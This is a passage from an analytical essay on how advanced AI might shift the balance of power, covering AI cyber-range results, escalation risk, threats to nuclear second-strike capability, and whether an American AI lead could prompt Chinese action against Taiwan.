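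Parts of the argument depend on AGI having only limited effects elsewhere. Deciding by coin toss does not protect an attacker whose messages the defender can read, so AI that excelled at breaking into networks could matter more than AI that excelled at strategy. If AGI greatly increased industrial production, resupply would be less of a constraint. The essay draws on wars between human commanders, and Weisiger acknowledges that nobody can predict what a "wonder-weapon" designed by AGI would look like.

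### Cyber offence and defence

Weisiger thinks cyber operations are where AGI is most likely to clearly outperform people, and AI has already changed this field faster than any other part of war. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range with no planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range had taken five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution cost $168.

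The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The test is good evidence that the models can do skilled work without human help, but weaker evidence that they could defeat a well-defended military network.

AISI also measures the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task would take a human. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every eight months, a country six months behind the leader can complete tasks about 59% as long as the leader can, compared with about 41%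 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to ten months behind the frontier in AISI's 2025 cyber evaluations, and the gap later narrowed. But AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump made by the leading models of spring 2026.

The RAND researchers nevertheless think AI could eventually favour defence. Today an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code. If AI helps programmers write software with far fewer flaws, attackers will have less to exploit. But an AI security system is itself a target, and an enemy who took control of it could gain access to the whole network. Older software would also stay vulnerable until someone replaced it, so attackers could have the advantage for years. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no single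 answer to which side AI will favour.

### Could a cyberattack decide a war?

Many experts expected cyberattacks to be decisive in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but they played a fairly modest role. CNAS (2025) attributes this partly to the labour required, since a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that constraint.

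Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyber weapons have almost always had only tactical effects. Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules complicate their planning, and they lack enough experts to attack on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts more than the other two problems, and thinks this will greatly expand what cyberattacks can achieve strategically.

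The AISI results support Sulmeyer's point about expertise, but they do not show that an attacker could predict the effects of disabling a country's power grid or military logistics. A government planning a war around a cyberattack would need the attack to work on a particular day and its effects to last long enough for its forces to take advantage. Weisiger adds that AI has no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from other networks. Launching more attacks could partly make up for this uncertainty, since an attacker with a thousand capable agents could still succeed if many of them failed.

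Any advantage might also be brief. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments that cyber superiority is fleeting and that attackers can quickly rebuild their capabilities. If so, a cyber lead would do more to make the balance of power volatile than to shift it gradually. It could also be dangerous, because a government might want to use its best attacks before the other side fixed the flaws they exploit. Members of two House committees have rehearsed such a crisis in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, playing the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

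### Faster decisions and escalation

Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, thinks the danger grows as AI moves from single weapons to whole theatres of war. AI in a drone or a radar has fairly limited effects. But when AI combines intelligence from many sources and assigns targets across a region, both sides can strike sooner and have less time to respond. Qi fears that such a battlefield could move too fast for human commanders or "seduce" them, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation neither side can contain. Opaque algorithms, bad data and fake videos would make mistakes more likely.

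As a hypothetical example, suppose a false warning of an attack takes ten minutes to check on average, with the same chance of an answer in each minute that the check is still running. A commander who can wait thirty minutes would still have no answer in about 5% of cases. With only five minutes, that figure would rise to 61%. If AI cut the average check to 100 seconds, the figure would fall back to 5%. Faster weapons are therefore most dangerous when they shorten the time for a decision by a larger proportion than AI shortens the time needed to check the facts.

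Qi notes that American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that China also calls for human control. But a commander who has only seconds to approve a computer's recommendation may have little real control over the decision. Each side also fears that the other will move faster, so neither wants to slow down alone, though Qi warns that a country could win this race and still become less secure.

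Qi proposes a communication channel used only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading. It could make warnings faster to check, but only if each side believed the other's answer within minutes, even while suspecting that an attack had already begun.

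## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country that lost a conventional war to an enemy with better AI could still destroy that enemy's cities, as long as some of its nuclear weapons survived. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike is called a *secure second strike*. *Counterforce* attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, and strategists call a counterforce attack that destroys the whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". The strongest claims about AI and the balance of power depend on AI either making such an attack possible or stopping the retaliation.

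### What a second strike protects

Fearon addresses this question in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, and without a powerful ally it would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion far too dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this does not change the danger of invading, and it has not helped the United States make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

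Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make a similar argument in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but Russia can still resist American pressure on matters it considers vital.

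If China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, an American lead in AI could leave China poorer and weaker in many disputes, but the United States could hardly overthrow its government by force. In the bargaining model, war would still do too much damage for either side to gain by fighting over most shifts in power. If China could not retaliate, an AI lead might become a decisive strategic advantage.

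Nuclear deterrence gives weaker protection to lesser interests. A threat to risk Beijing or Los Angeles over a small piece of territory is hard to believe, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize or defend such territory.

### Three ways to remove it

Lalwani describes three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the systems that transmit the order to launch, or intercept the missiles in flight.

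An attacker must find the weapons before destroying them. China and Russia put some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or beneath cloud. American satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts probably already collect more data than analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to searching it. Pictures from parades in Beijing could help train it to recognise the launchers. China could respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, or by attacking satellites in a crisis.

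Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But watching whole oceans would take an enormous number of sensors, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy can also imitate a submarine by playing a recording of one through an underwater loudspeaker.

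Command systems may be the most exposed to AI because models have quickly improved at hacking. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. But an attacker could not rehearse on the real networks without risking discovery, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Cutting off the leaders also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists. According to most accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the general staff did not respond.

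Missile defence has to track warheads moving at about twenty times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them within about thirty minutes. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American plan to spend around $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by sea. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

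### Chang's simulation

Chang's 2021 dissertation, which also studies autonomous weapons, simulates a nuclear war between the United States and China, focusing on how well AI could track land-based mobile launchers. Chang measures the "effective counterforce area", which is the area American nuclear weapons would have to destroy to carry out a splendid first strike. In the simulation, AI reduced this area by a factor of 10 to 100.

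A made-up example shows how better tracking could have such a large effect. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 40 km of where a satellite detected it an hour earlier, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If ten minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the area is about 140 square kilometres. If one warhead could destroy any launcher within 50 square kilometres, an attack on 100 launchers would take about 10,000 warheads in the first case and 300 in the second. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, enough for the second attack but not the first.

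In Chang's simulation, the smaller area made an American first strike successful when Chinese forces were at low to medium alert. But an American president would be most likely to consider a first strike during a severe crisis, when China would probably have raised its alert level and dispersed its launchers. Chang also found that China had countermeasures, and predicted greater nuclear tension as a result. The simulation focused on land, so it remains unclear whether AI could find submarines. China's arsenal has also grown considerably since 2021.

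### How exposed is China now?

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* suggests that China's arsenal is less secure than its size implies, even without a leap in AI. Using Wu Riqiang's 2020 model, it estimates that none of China's missile silos would survive an American attack today, because American warheads are very accurate and satellite pictures show where the silos are. Even if China filled its new silos with armed missiles by 2035, only two or three missiles would survive.

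China's submarines add little to its nuclear deterrent. CSIS describes them as about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to waters from which even their newest missiles could not reach most of the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China tested an older submarine missile at its full range of more than 7,200 km in July 2026. From waters near China, that range covers Hawaii and Alaska but not the contiguous United States.

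Mobile launchers are therefore China's best protection. If American surveillance keeps improving, an American strike in the 2030s could leave China with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads, even if its forces were on high alert. Each of these warheads would be about twenty times as powerful as the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945.

CSIS nevertheless thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this weakness. Washington would want to hold perhaps half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, which would leave too few warheads for the attack. Conventional cruise missiles could not reach the silo fields deep inside China, and the United States might already have used many of these missiles earlier in a war.

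Recent experience also suggests how difficult the task is. In June 2025 Israel hunted Iran's mobile missile launchers, drawing on years of spying and using drones it had smuggled into the country. It claims to have destroyed 120, about a third of Iran's force. That greatly reduced Iran's missile attacks, but a strike on a nuclear power that missed two-thirds of its launchers would be a catastrophe.

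### How close to perfect is close enough?

If an attacker has a probability q of destroying each of N warheads, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − q^N

The table shows this chance for arsenals of different sizes. The last row is close to the size of China's arsenal today.

| Warheads | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
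| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 600 | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |

An attack that is 95% effective against 600 warheads leaves about 30, roughly as many as CSIS expects to survive in its high-alert case. Even at 99%, an average of six survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 600, the attacker would need to keep the chance of missing each warhead to about 1 in 5,700.

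Missile defence would help against any warheads that survived. If 30 did and China launched them all, a defence that stopped each one with 90% probability would still have a 96% chance of letting at least one through. At 99%, that chance would fall to 26%.

Assuming that each warhead's survival is independent of the others' makes China look safer than it is. Most of China's warheads are in storage, and Kristensen (2026) estimates that only about 34 may have been on missiles in January, though this figure is very uncertain. If 600 warheads were split evenly among twenty depots, and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each depot and everything in it, the chance that any warheads survived would be 18%. It would be 99.8% if the attacker had to destroy each warhead separately with the same odds. However, a single surviving depot would still hold 30 warheads.

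An attacker also cannot be sure of q. If there were a 10% chance that China had found a way to fool the American tracking system, the attack would have at least about a 10% chance of failing, however well the system performed otherwise. The system could pass every exercise and still have this flaw, because nobody can test it on China's real forces while China is trying to hide them.

### The case that deterrence will hold

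Fearon's argument centres on this problem of untested confidence. A first strike would require sensors, missiles and people to work together through thousands of steps on the first attempt. AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions because there is no real data on such an event. He therefore doubts that AGI could even estimate the probability of success reliably.

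The defender has many inexpensive options. It could isolate its command systems further from other networks, carry codes on paper, and choose routes at random. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of enemy ships. Fearon even suggests that a desperate state might hide small nuclear devices inside its rival's territory. This would be extremely dangerous, but because it is possible, an attacker could not be sure it had removed every means of retaliation.

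Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, including those of a country's leaders, but he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. He also objects to crediting AI with any ability the laws of physics allow. One can imagine unlimited threats on that basis, with no way to plan for them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are somewhat less confident about the technology but add a political obstacle. If an AI system told a president that it knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, the president would have to trust it enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. According to Rodriguez's highlights of the interview, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack.

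Both arguments are strongest for arsenals that are already well protected. Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against "well-postured" nuclear forces, but the CSIS estimates suggest that China's forces are not yet well-postured. China has ways to fix this, but they take time, and Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI advances faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, one side could at times be unusually vulnerable. The United States had this kind of advantage in tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War, though it was never good enough for a disarming first strike.

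### The case that an AI gap could break it

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that nuclear arsenals have remained effective so far because defending against them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, the interceptor might cost only $100,000, and a country with much better AI could build defences faster than its rival could build missiles.

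The same savings would pay for many radar satellites to detect submarine wakes and mobile launchers, lasers to look for submarines down to 200 metres, and drones to follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the taboo against one. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could achieve all this in two to five years.

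The cost argument is weaker than it appears. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, that would lower the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. A price of $100,000 would require a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs, which include materials, welding and launch operations. Pimpale responds that the price of parts includes a lot of expensive engineering. A device that satellites use to find their direction can cost over $100,000, although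 its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. China is only months behind in AI by current estimates, so its missiles, decoys and launchers would become cheaper too. His scenario requires a much larger gap, the kind that would develop if the leader's research accelerated and the rival's did not.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, raises a different possibility, that AI could make undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles, would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensors would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers expected at the end of its life.

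Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. A century of scientific progress would not by itself put sensors in the water, and AI could also improve ways of hiding submarines. But submarines are meant to last for decades, so navies cannot easily replace a design that stops working. The United States also relies on its submarines much more than China does, so better undersea sensing could hurt it more if China made the breakthrough first or copied it quickly.

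The danger would depend partly on how visible the advance was. A rival could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and would have years to respond, but also years to consider a preventive attack. Winter-Levy points out that a leap in the United States' ability to analyse data it already collects might be almost invisible. China would then have no warning and no reason to improve its defences. If it later suspected such a leap, it could not easily confirm it.

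### What China's build-up shows

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it has also built some 320 silos for long-range missiles since 2020, and that the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Some American officials see the buildup as an attempt to match the United States or to prepare for limited nuclear war. Beijing says that its policy has not changed and that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires.

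Zhang uses Chinese sources to argue that China's nuclear build-up is mainly a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. China's leaders have long wanted to be able to retaliate reliably against their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could hit Soviet cities. The resulting force posed almost no threat to the United States. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16.

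The silos fit this explanation poorly because they are the easiest targets to find. They would still force an attacker to use more warheads. Destroying 320 silos at two warheads each would take 640, about a sixth of the usable American stockpile. The silos would also be useful if China planned to launch its missiles before the attack arrived. But CSIS notes that other experts attribute them to a desire for great-power status or even nuclear superiority, and thinks China probably has several conflicting motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) questions whether China is still committed to its traditional, limited goal of stability with the United States. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) considers the worst-case interpretations possible but not necessarily the most likely.

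If Zhang is right about the dates, fear of modern AI cannot have started the build-up. The build-up is still evidence of how China responds when it doubts its second-strike capability. China spent heavily on more weapons, and American officials took those weapons as a sign of aggression. The response was also slow. Ten years after the decision, most Chinese warheads are still in storage and the submarines are still noisy, whereas the attacker Pimpale describes would need only two to five years.

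### Faster launches and delegated authority

A government that cannot wait ten years can protect its missiles faster by preparing to launch them earlier in an attack. The Pentagon says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", which means firing after it detects an attack but before the first warheads explode. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which suggests it could empty many silos rapidly. The article does not present the Pentagon's claim as confirmed.

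This posture makes false alarms much more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was an error. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to recognise such an error. Developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

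The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds a similar risk in China. One safeguard against false alarms is to require two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites, to detect the same attack. Chinese experts are interested in merging sensor data and optimistic that AI can recognise a false alarm, and both attitudes could weaken this safeguard.

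Even a real improvement in early warning could increase the danger. Suppose that in a tense year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, which the system would certainly detect, and a 1 in 100 chance of a convincing false alarm. Only about 9% of alarms would be real, so leaders who knew this would probably wait. If AI cut the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000, half of all alarms would be real, and the same leaders might launch. Accidental nuclear war would then be more likely, even though the system made fewer mistakes.

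Leaders who feared that an attack would kill them or cut their communications could also give local commanders advance authority to launch. This would make retaliation more certain, but it would also let more people start a nuclear war by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more states trust their second strike, the less likely they are to take such risks. It adds that restraint is also encouraged because leaders usually want to keep control over escalation and armed forces want systems that work. The Chinese Communist Party's long-standing insistence on central control makes broad delegation less likely in China, though a serious fear of losing the whole arsenal could change that.

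These reactions could all happen even if a disarming strike were impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, so a government could attack first because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first. Raising alert levels is the quickest way for China to protect its missiles, but in such a crisis it could also convince Washington that China was about to launch them.

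## Whether an American lead would bring forward action against Taiwan

China's nuclear weapons can deter an American attack, but they don't prevent American companies from building better AI. China might slow those companies down by cutting off their supply of chips. Nearly all the most powerful AI chips come from Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own and has never ruled out taking by force.

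The argument that AI could bring forward Chinese action against Taiwan has four premises:

1. American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan.
2. China's leaders come to expect that AI will give the United States a lasting advantage.
3. Action against Taiwan would reduce that advantage.
4. Reducing it is worth the cost of a war.

If all four are true, China should act sooner than it otherwise would. The action could be an invasion, a blockade or a missile strike on the chip factories.

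### From silicon shield to target

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, made the argument in February 2025 in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He starts with China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone. China's military and industrial position improves every year, so waiting has been prudent. Chinese companies have also needed chips from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading chipmaker, and a war would probably destroy its factories. This protection is often called Taiwan's "silicon shield".

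Thompson thinks American export controls have weakened the shield. Chinese companies are learning to manage with chips from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, while the American AI industry depends completely on TSMC. He argues that if the United States developed AI that mattered in war while China was cut off, it would be prudent for China to move "sooner rather than later".

He has since made the argument more strongly. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, he argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to remove TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. He repeated this in a March interview with TBPN, an online talk show, and complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes chip sales to China without thinking enough about the danger to Taiwan.

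The stronger version has a timing problem. If the American advantage were already impossible to overcome, bombing the factories would not remove the AI running in American data centres. China would have to act earlier, while it was still unsure that the advantage was coming.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) makes a more cautious case. It predicts that politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, with AI as an additional reason to hurry. It also argues that cutting off Taiwan will do less harm to American AI once TSMC's foreign factories can meet more of America's demand, so China would gain most by acting before then.

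*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article, suggests a less drastic motive. It predicts that China, if cornered by technology controls, would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. China could get that leverage by threatening chip shipments without destroying anything, but a failed threat might still lead to war.

### How much production has left the island?

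American dependence on Taiwan is the easiest premise to establish. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, TSMC was the only company making the most advanced chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires. It makes most of Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips, but Thompson points out that TSMC makes those too.

TSMC opened an advanced factory in Arizona in late 2024, and by 2025 it was making chips there for Nvidia. As of January 2026, however, these chips still had to go to Taiwan for testing and packaging, the step that turns a bare piece of silicon into a usable component. A missile strike on Taiwan could therefore interrupt the supply of chips made in Arizona.

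TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to factories, packaging and research in the United States. *TSMC, SK Hynix, Intel face AI chip and cash flow inflection* (Rod Chang, 2026) discusses a pledge of another $100 billion. But these sums are a poor guide to how many chips the United States could get without Taiwan in the next two years. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years to build. He expected the company's planned investment of $52–56 billion in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027.

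Intel and Samsung could not quickly fill the gap. Thompson notes that it takes years to get a chip working on another company's production process. Chipmaking tools are also scarce. Patel (2026), in *What will computer chips look like in 2045?*, reports that Intel's chief technology officer says the company could at most double its output of leading-edge wafers with the tools that exist in the world today.

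Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Even then, it would need Taiwan's older and cheaper chips, which go into cars, refrigerators and AI servers. Thompson argues that companies have no commercial reason to build new factories for these chips while TSMC's old factories are running.

### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

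An American lead in AI gives Beijing a reason to act against Taiwan sooner only if China's leaders expect that lead to be large and lasting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and see current AI as a promising step that will probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a huge state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. The government was instead promoting the use of AI across the economy through its AI+ Initiative.

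Official statements mostly support them. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that the main message was to be self-reliant and "maintain an application-oriented approach". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds similar priorities in Chinese companies, which compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Some people in Chinese AI do talk about AGI, including two of the most important, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu.

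Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets government officials, gives unusually detailed reasons for patience. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to the Daoist quest for immortality. He thinks AI might keep getting closer to superintelligence without ever reaching it. He expects American speculation in AI to become hysterical between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse.

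Di wants China to use AI in mines, ports, hospitals and factories, and to sell it cheaply abroad, at a loss if necessary. More than six billion people live outside China and the US, and he believes whoever gets their data and money will improve fastest. He also expects China to begin a "strategic counterattack" in chips within five years.

A government that agreed with Di would have little reason to hurry over Taiwan, because it would think its rival was wasting a fortune while its own chips were getting better. But some of his evidence is out of date. He mentions companies that found AI made programming less efficient, but METR has since found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Officials who shared his doubts in 2025 may have changed their minds by 2027.

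The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that AGI is already part of China's state planning. It cites a Politburo session in 2018, local AGI programmes from 2020, and the AI+ Action plan of August 2025, which it says set AGI-linked targets. On this view, the Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and thinks each helps the other. Both sides can cite the AI+ policy as evidence partly because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a plan that uses it may not be about machines that match people at everything.

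The most recent assessment, by Jacob Stokes of CNAS in August 2026, falls between the two. Stokes considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that its approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. If Stokes is right, China's leaders probably have no settled belief about AGI that would make them act soon.

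However, the danger to Taiwan depends more on whether China fears an American AGI than on whether it is racing to build its own. A government might decide that it could not win such a race, put its money into AI adoption, and still be terrified of the United States winning, which would be especially dangerous. The advisers described by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are not in this position, because people who think AGI is far away have little reason to fear an American one.

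Their scepticism could change quickly. Much of this evidence dates from 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos surprised people in China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that faster American progress, continued export controls and escalating rhetoric could make Chinese leaders reconsider. Stokes also points out that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, so Beijing could misjudge how close the United States was to achieving it.

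To bring forward action against Taiwan, even alarmed Chinese leaders would need to think that China could not catch up. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers a lasting, decisive American advantage unlikely, because Chinese laboratories tend to be only months behind. China also has responses that would do it much less harm than war. Stalin reacted to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and Beijing could similarly pool its companies' chips in a single project. It could also restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American industry needs, as it did in 2025. A sudden merger of China's leading AI laboratories would be a useful sign that its leaders had changed their minds.

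### What would happen to each country's compute?

If Taiwan's factories stopped, American data centres would keep running, but they would get few new chips. Patel writes that AI compute has tripled every year for the last decade. At that rate, two-thirds of the compute that will exist in a year has not been installed yet, so the shortage would matter quickly. China would do the most damage by acting several years before AGI arrived, which is also when it would be least sure that AGI was coming.

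The silicon shield still offers Taiwan some protection, because China would lose compute too. Washington could cut off much of the compute China rents from foreign data centres. China's own chip factories would also struggle, because SMIC's most advanced process relies almost entirely on Western equipment, which needs spare parts and servicing.

In a made-up example based on Dan Wang's estimate of a sevenfold American lead, the United States has 700 units of compute and China has 100, including 40 it rents abroad. Taiwan's factories then stop, and China loses the rented chips. Factories outside Taiwan add 70 units a year for the United States. Chinese factories add 60 units a year, or only 20 if they run short of parts.

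| Years after the factories stop | American compute | Chinese compute (adding 60 a year) | American lead | Chinese compute (adding 20 a year) | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 60 | 11.7 to 1 | 60 | 11.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 770 | 120 | 6.4 to 1 | 80 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 840 | 180 | 4.7 to 1 | 100 | 8.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 910 | 240 | 3.8 to 1 | 120 | 7.6 to 1 |

At first the attack makes China's relative position worse. If Chinese factories keep working well, the gap returns to seven to one in about ten months and then keeps narrowing; otherwise, getting back to seven to one takes four years. China's gain therefore depends on whether its chip industry could keep producing during a war, possibly under a blockade.

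China would also have much less compute than if it had stayed at peace. If both countries had instead doubled their compute every year, China would have had 800 units after three years, rather than 240 or 120. A government that feared American domination might accept that loss, but it would be terrible for one that mainly wanted AI in its hospitals and factories, as Beijing says it does.

China could hardly make up the loss by capturing TSMC. Thompson expects an invasion to destroy the company's factories. Even if some survived, China would need imported parts and the cooperation of Taiwanese engineers to run them.

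### Would it be worth a war?

Even a conventional war would be enormously costly. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says in Rest of World's *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* that a serious disruption in Taiwan would cause a far greater economic shock than any since the Second World War. China depends heavily on trade, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that it already has high youth unemployment and a troubled property market.

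Thompson's argument is about timing, so the right comparison is between attacking now and keeping the option to attack later. In an invented example, China's leaders value the status quo at 0, an attack today at −30 because of the likely losses and the risk of failure, and an attack in five years, with stronger forces, at +10. If American AI only ruled out the later attack, they would be left with 0, which is still better than −30, so losing the later opportunity would not be a good enough reason to attack today.

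The result changes if China's leaders think American AI would leave them much worse off. Suppose American dominance would be worth −100 to them and would also rule out the later attack. If attacking now were certain to prevent that dominance, they should attack if they thought it was more than about 36% likely without an attack. If attacking would only halve the risk, the threshold rises to 67%. Doubt about whether a chip shortage would stop the United States therefore makes an attack much harder to justify.

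The argument is more worrying because even a failed invasion would probably wreck the factories, which could slow American AI. A missile strike could wreck them without a landing force, but it would probably start the same war without winning China control of Taiwan, which the Communist Party has wanted all along.

### Older motives and current readiness

The Party claimed Taiwan decades before there were concerns about an AI race, and it has staked its legitimacy on eventually gaining control of the island. The much-discussed date of 2027 also predates the current AI boom. In March 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top American commander in the Pacific, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had told his armed forces to be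 ready to invade successfully by 2027.

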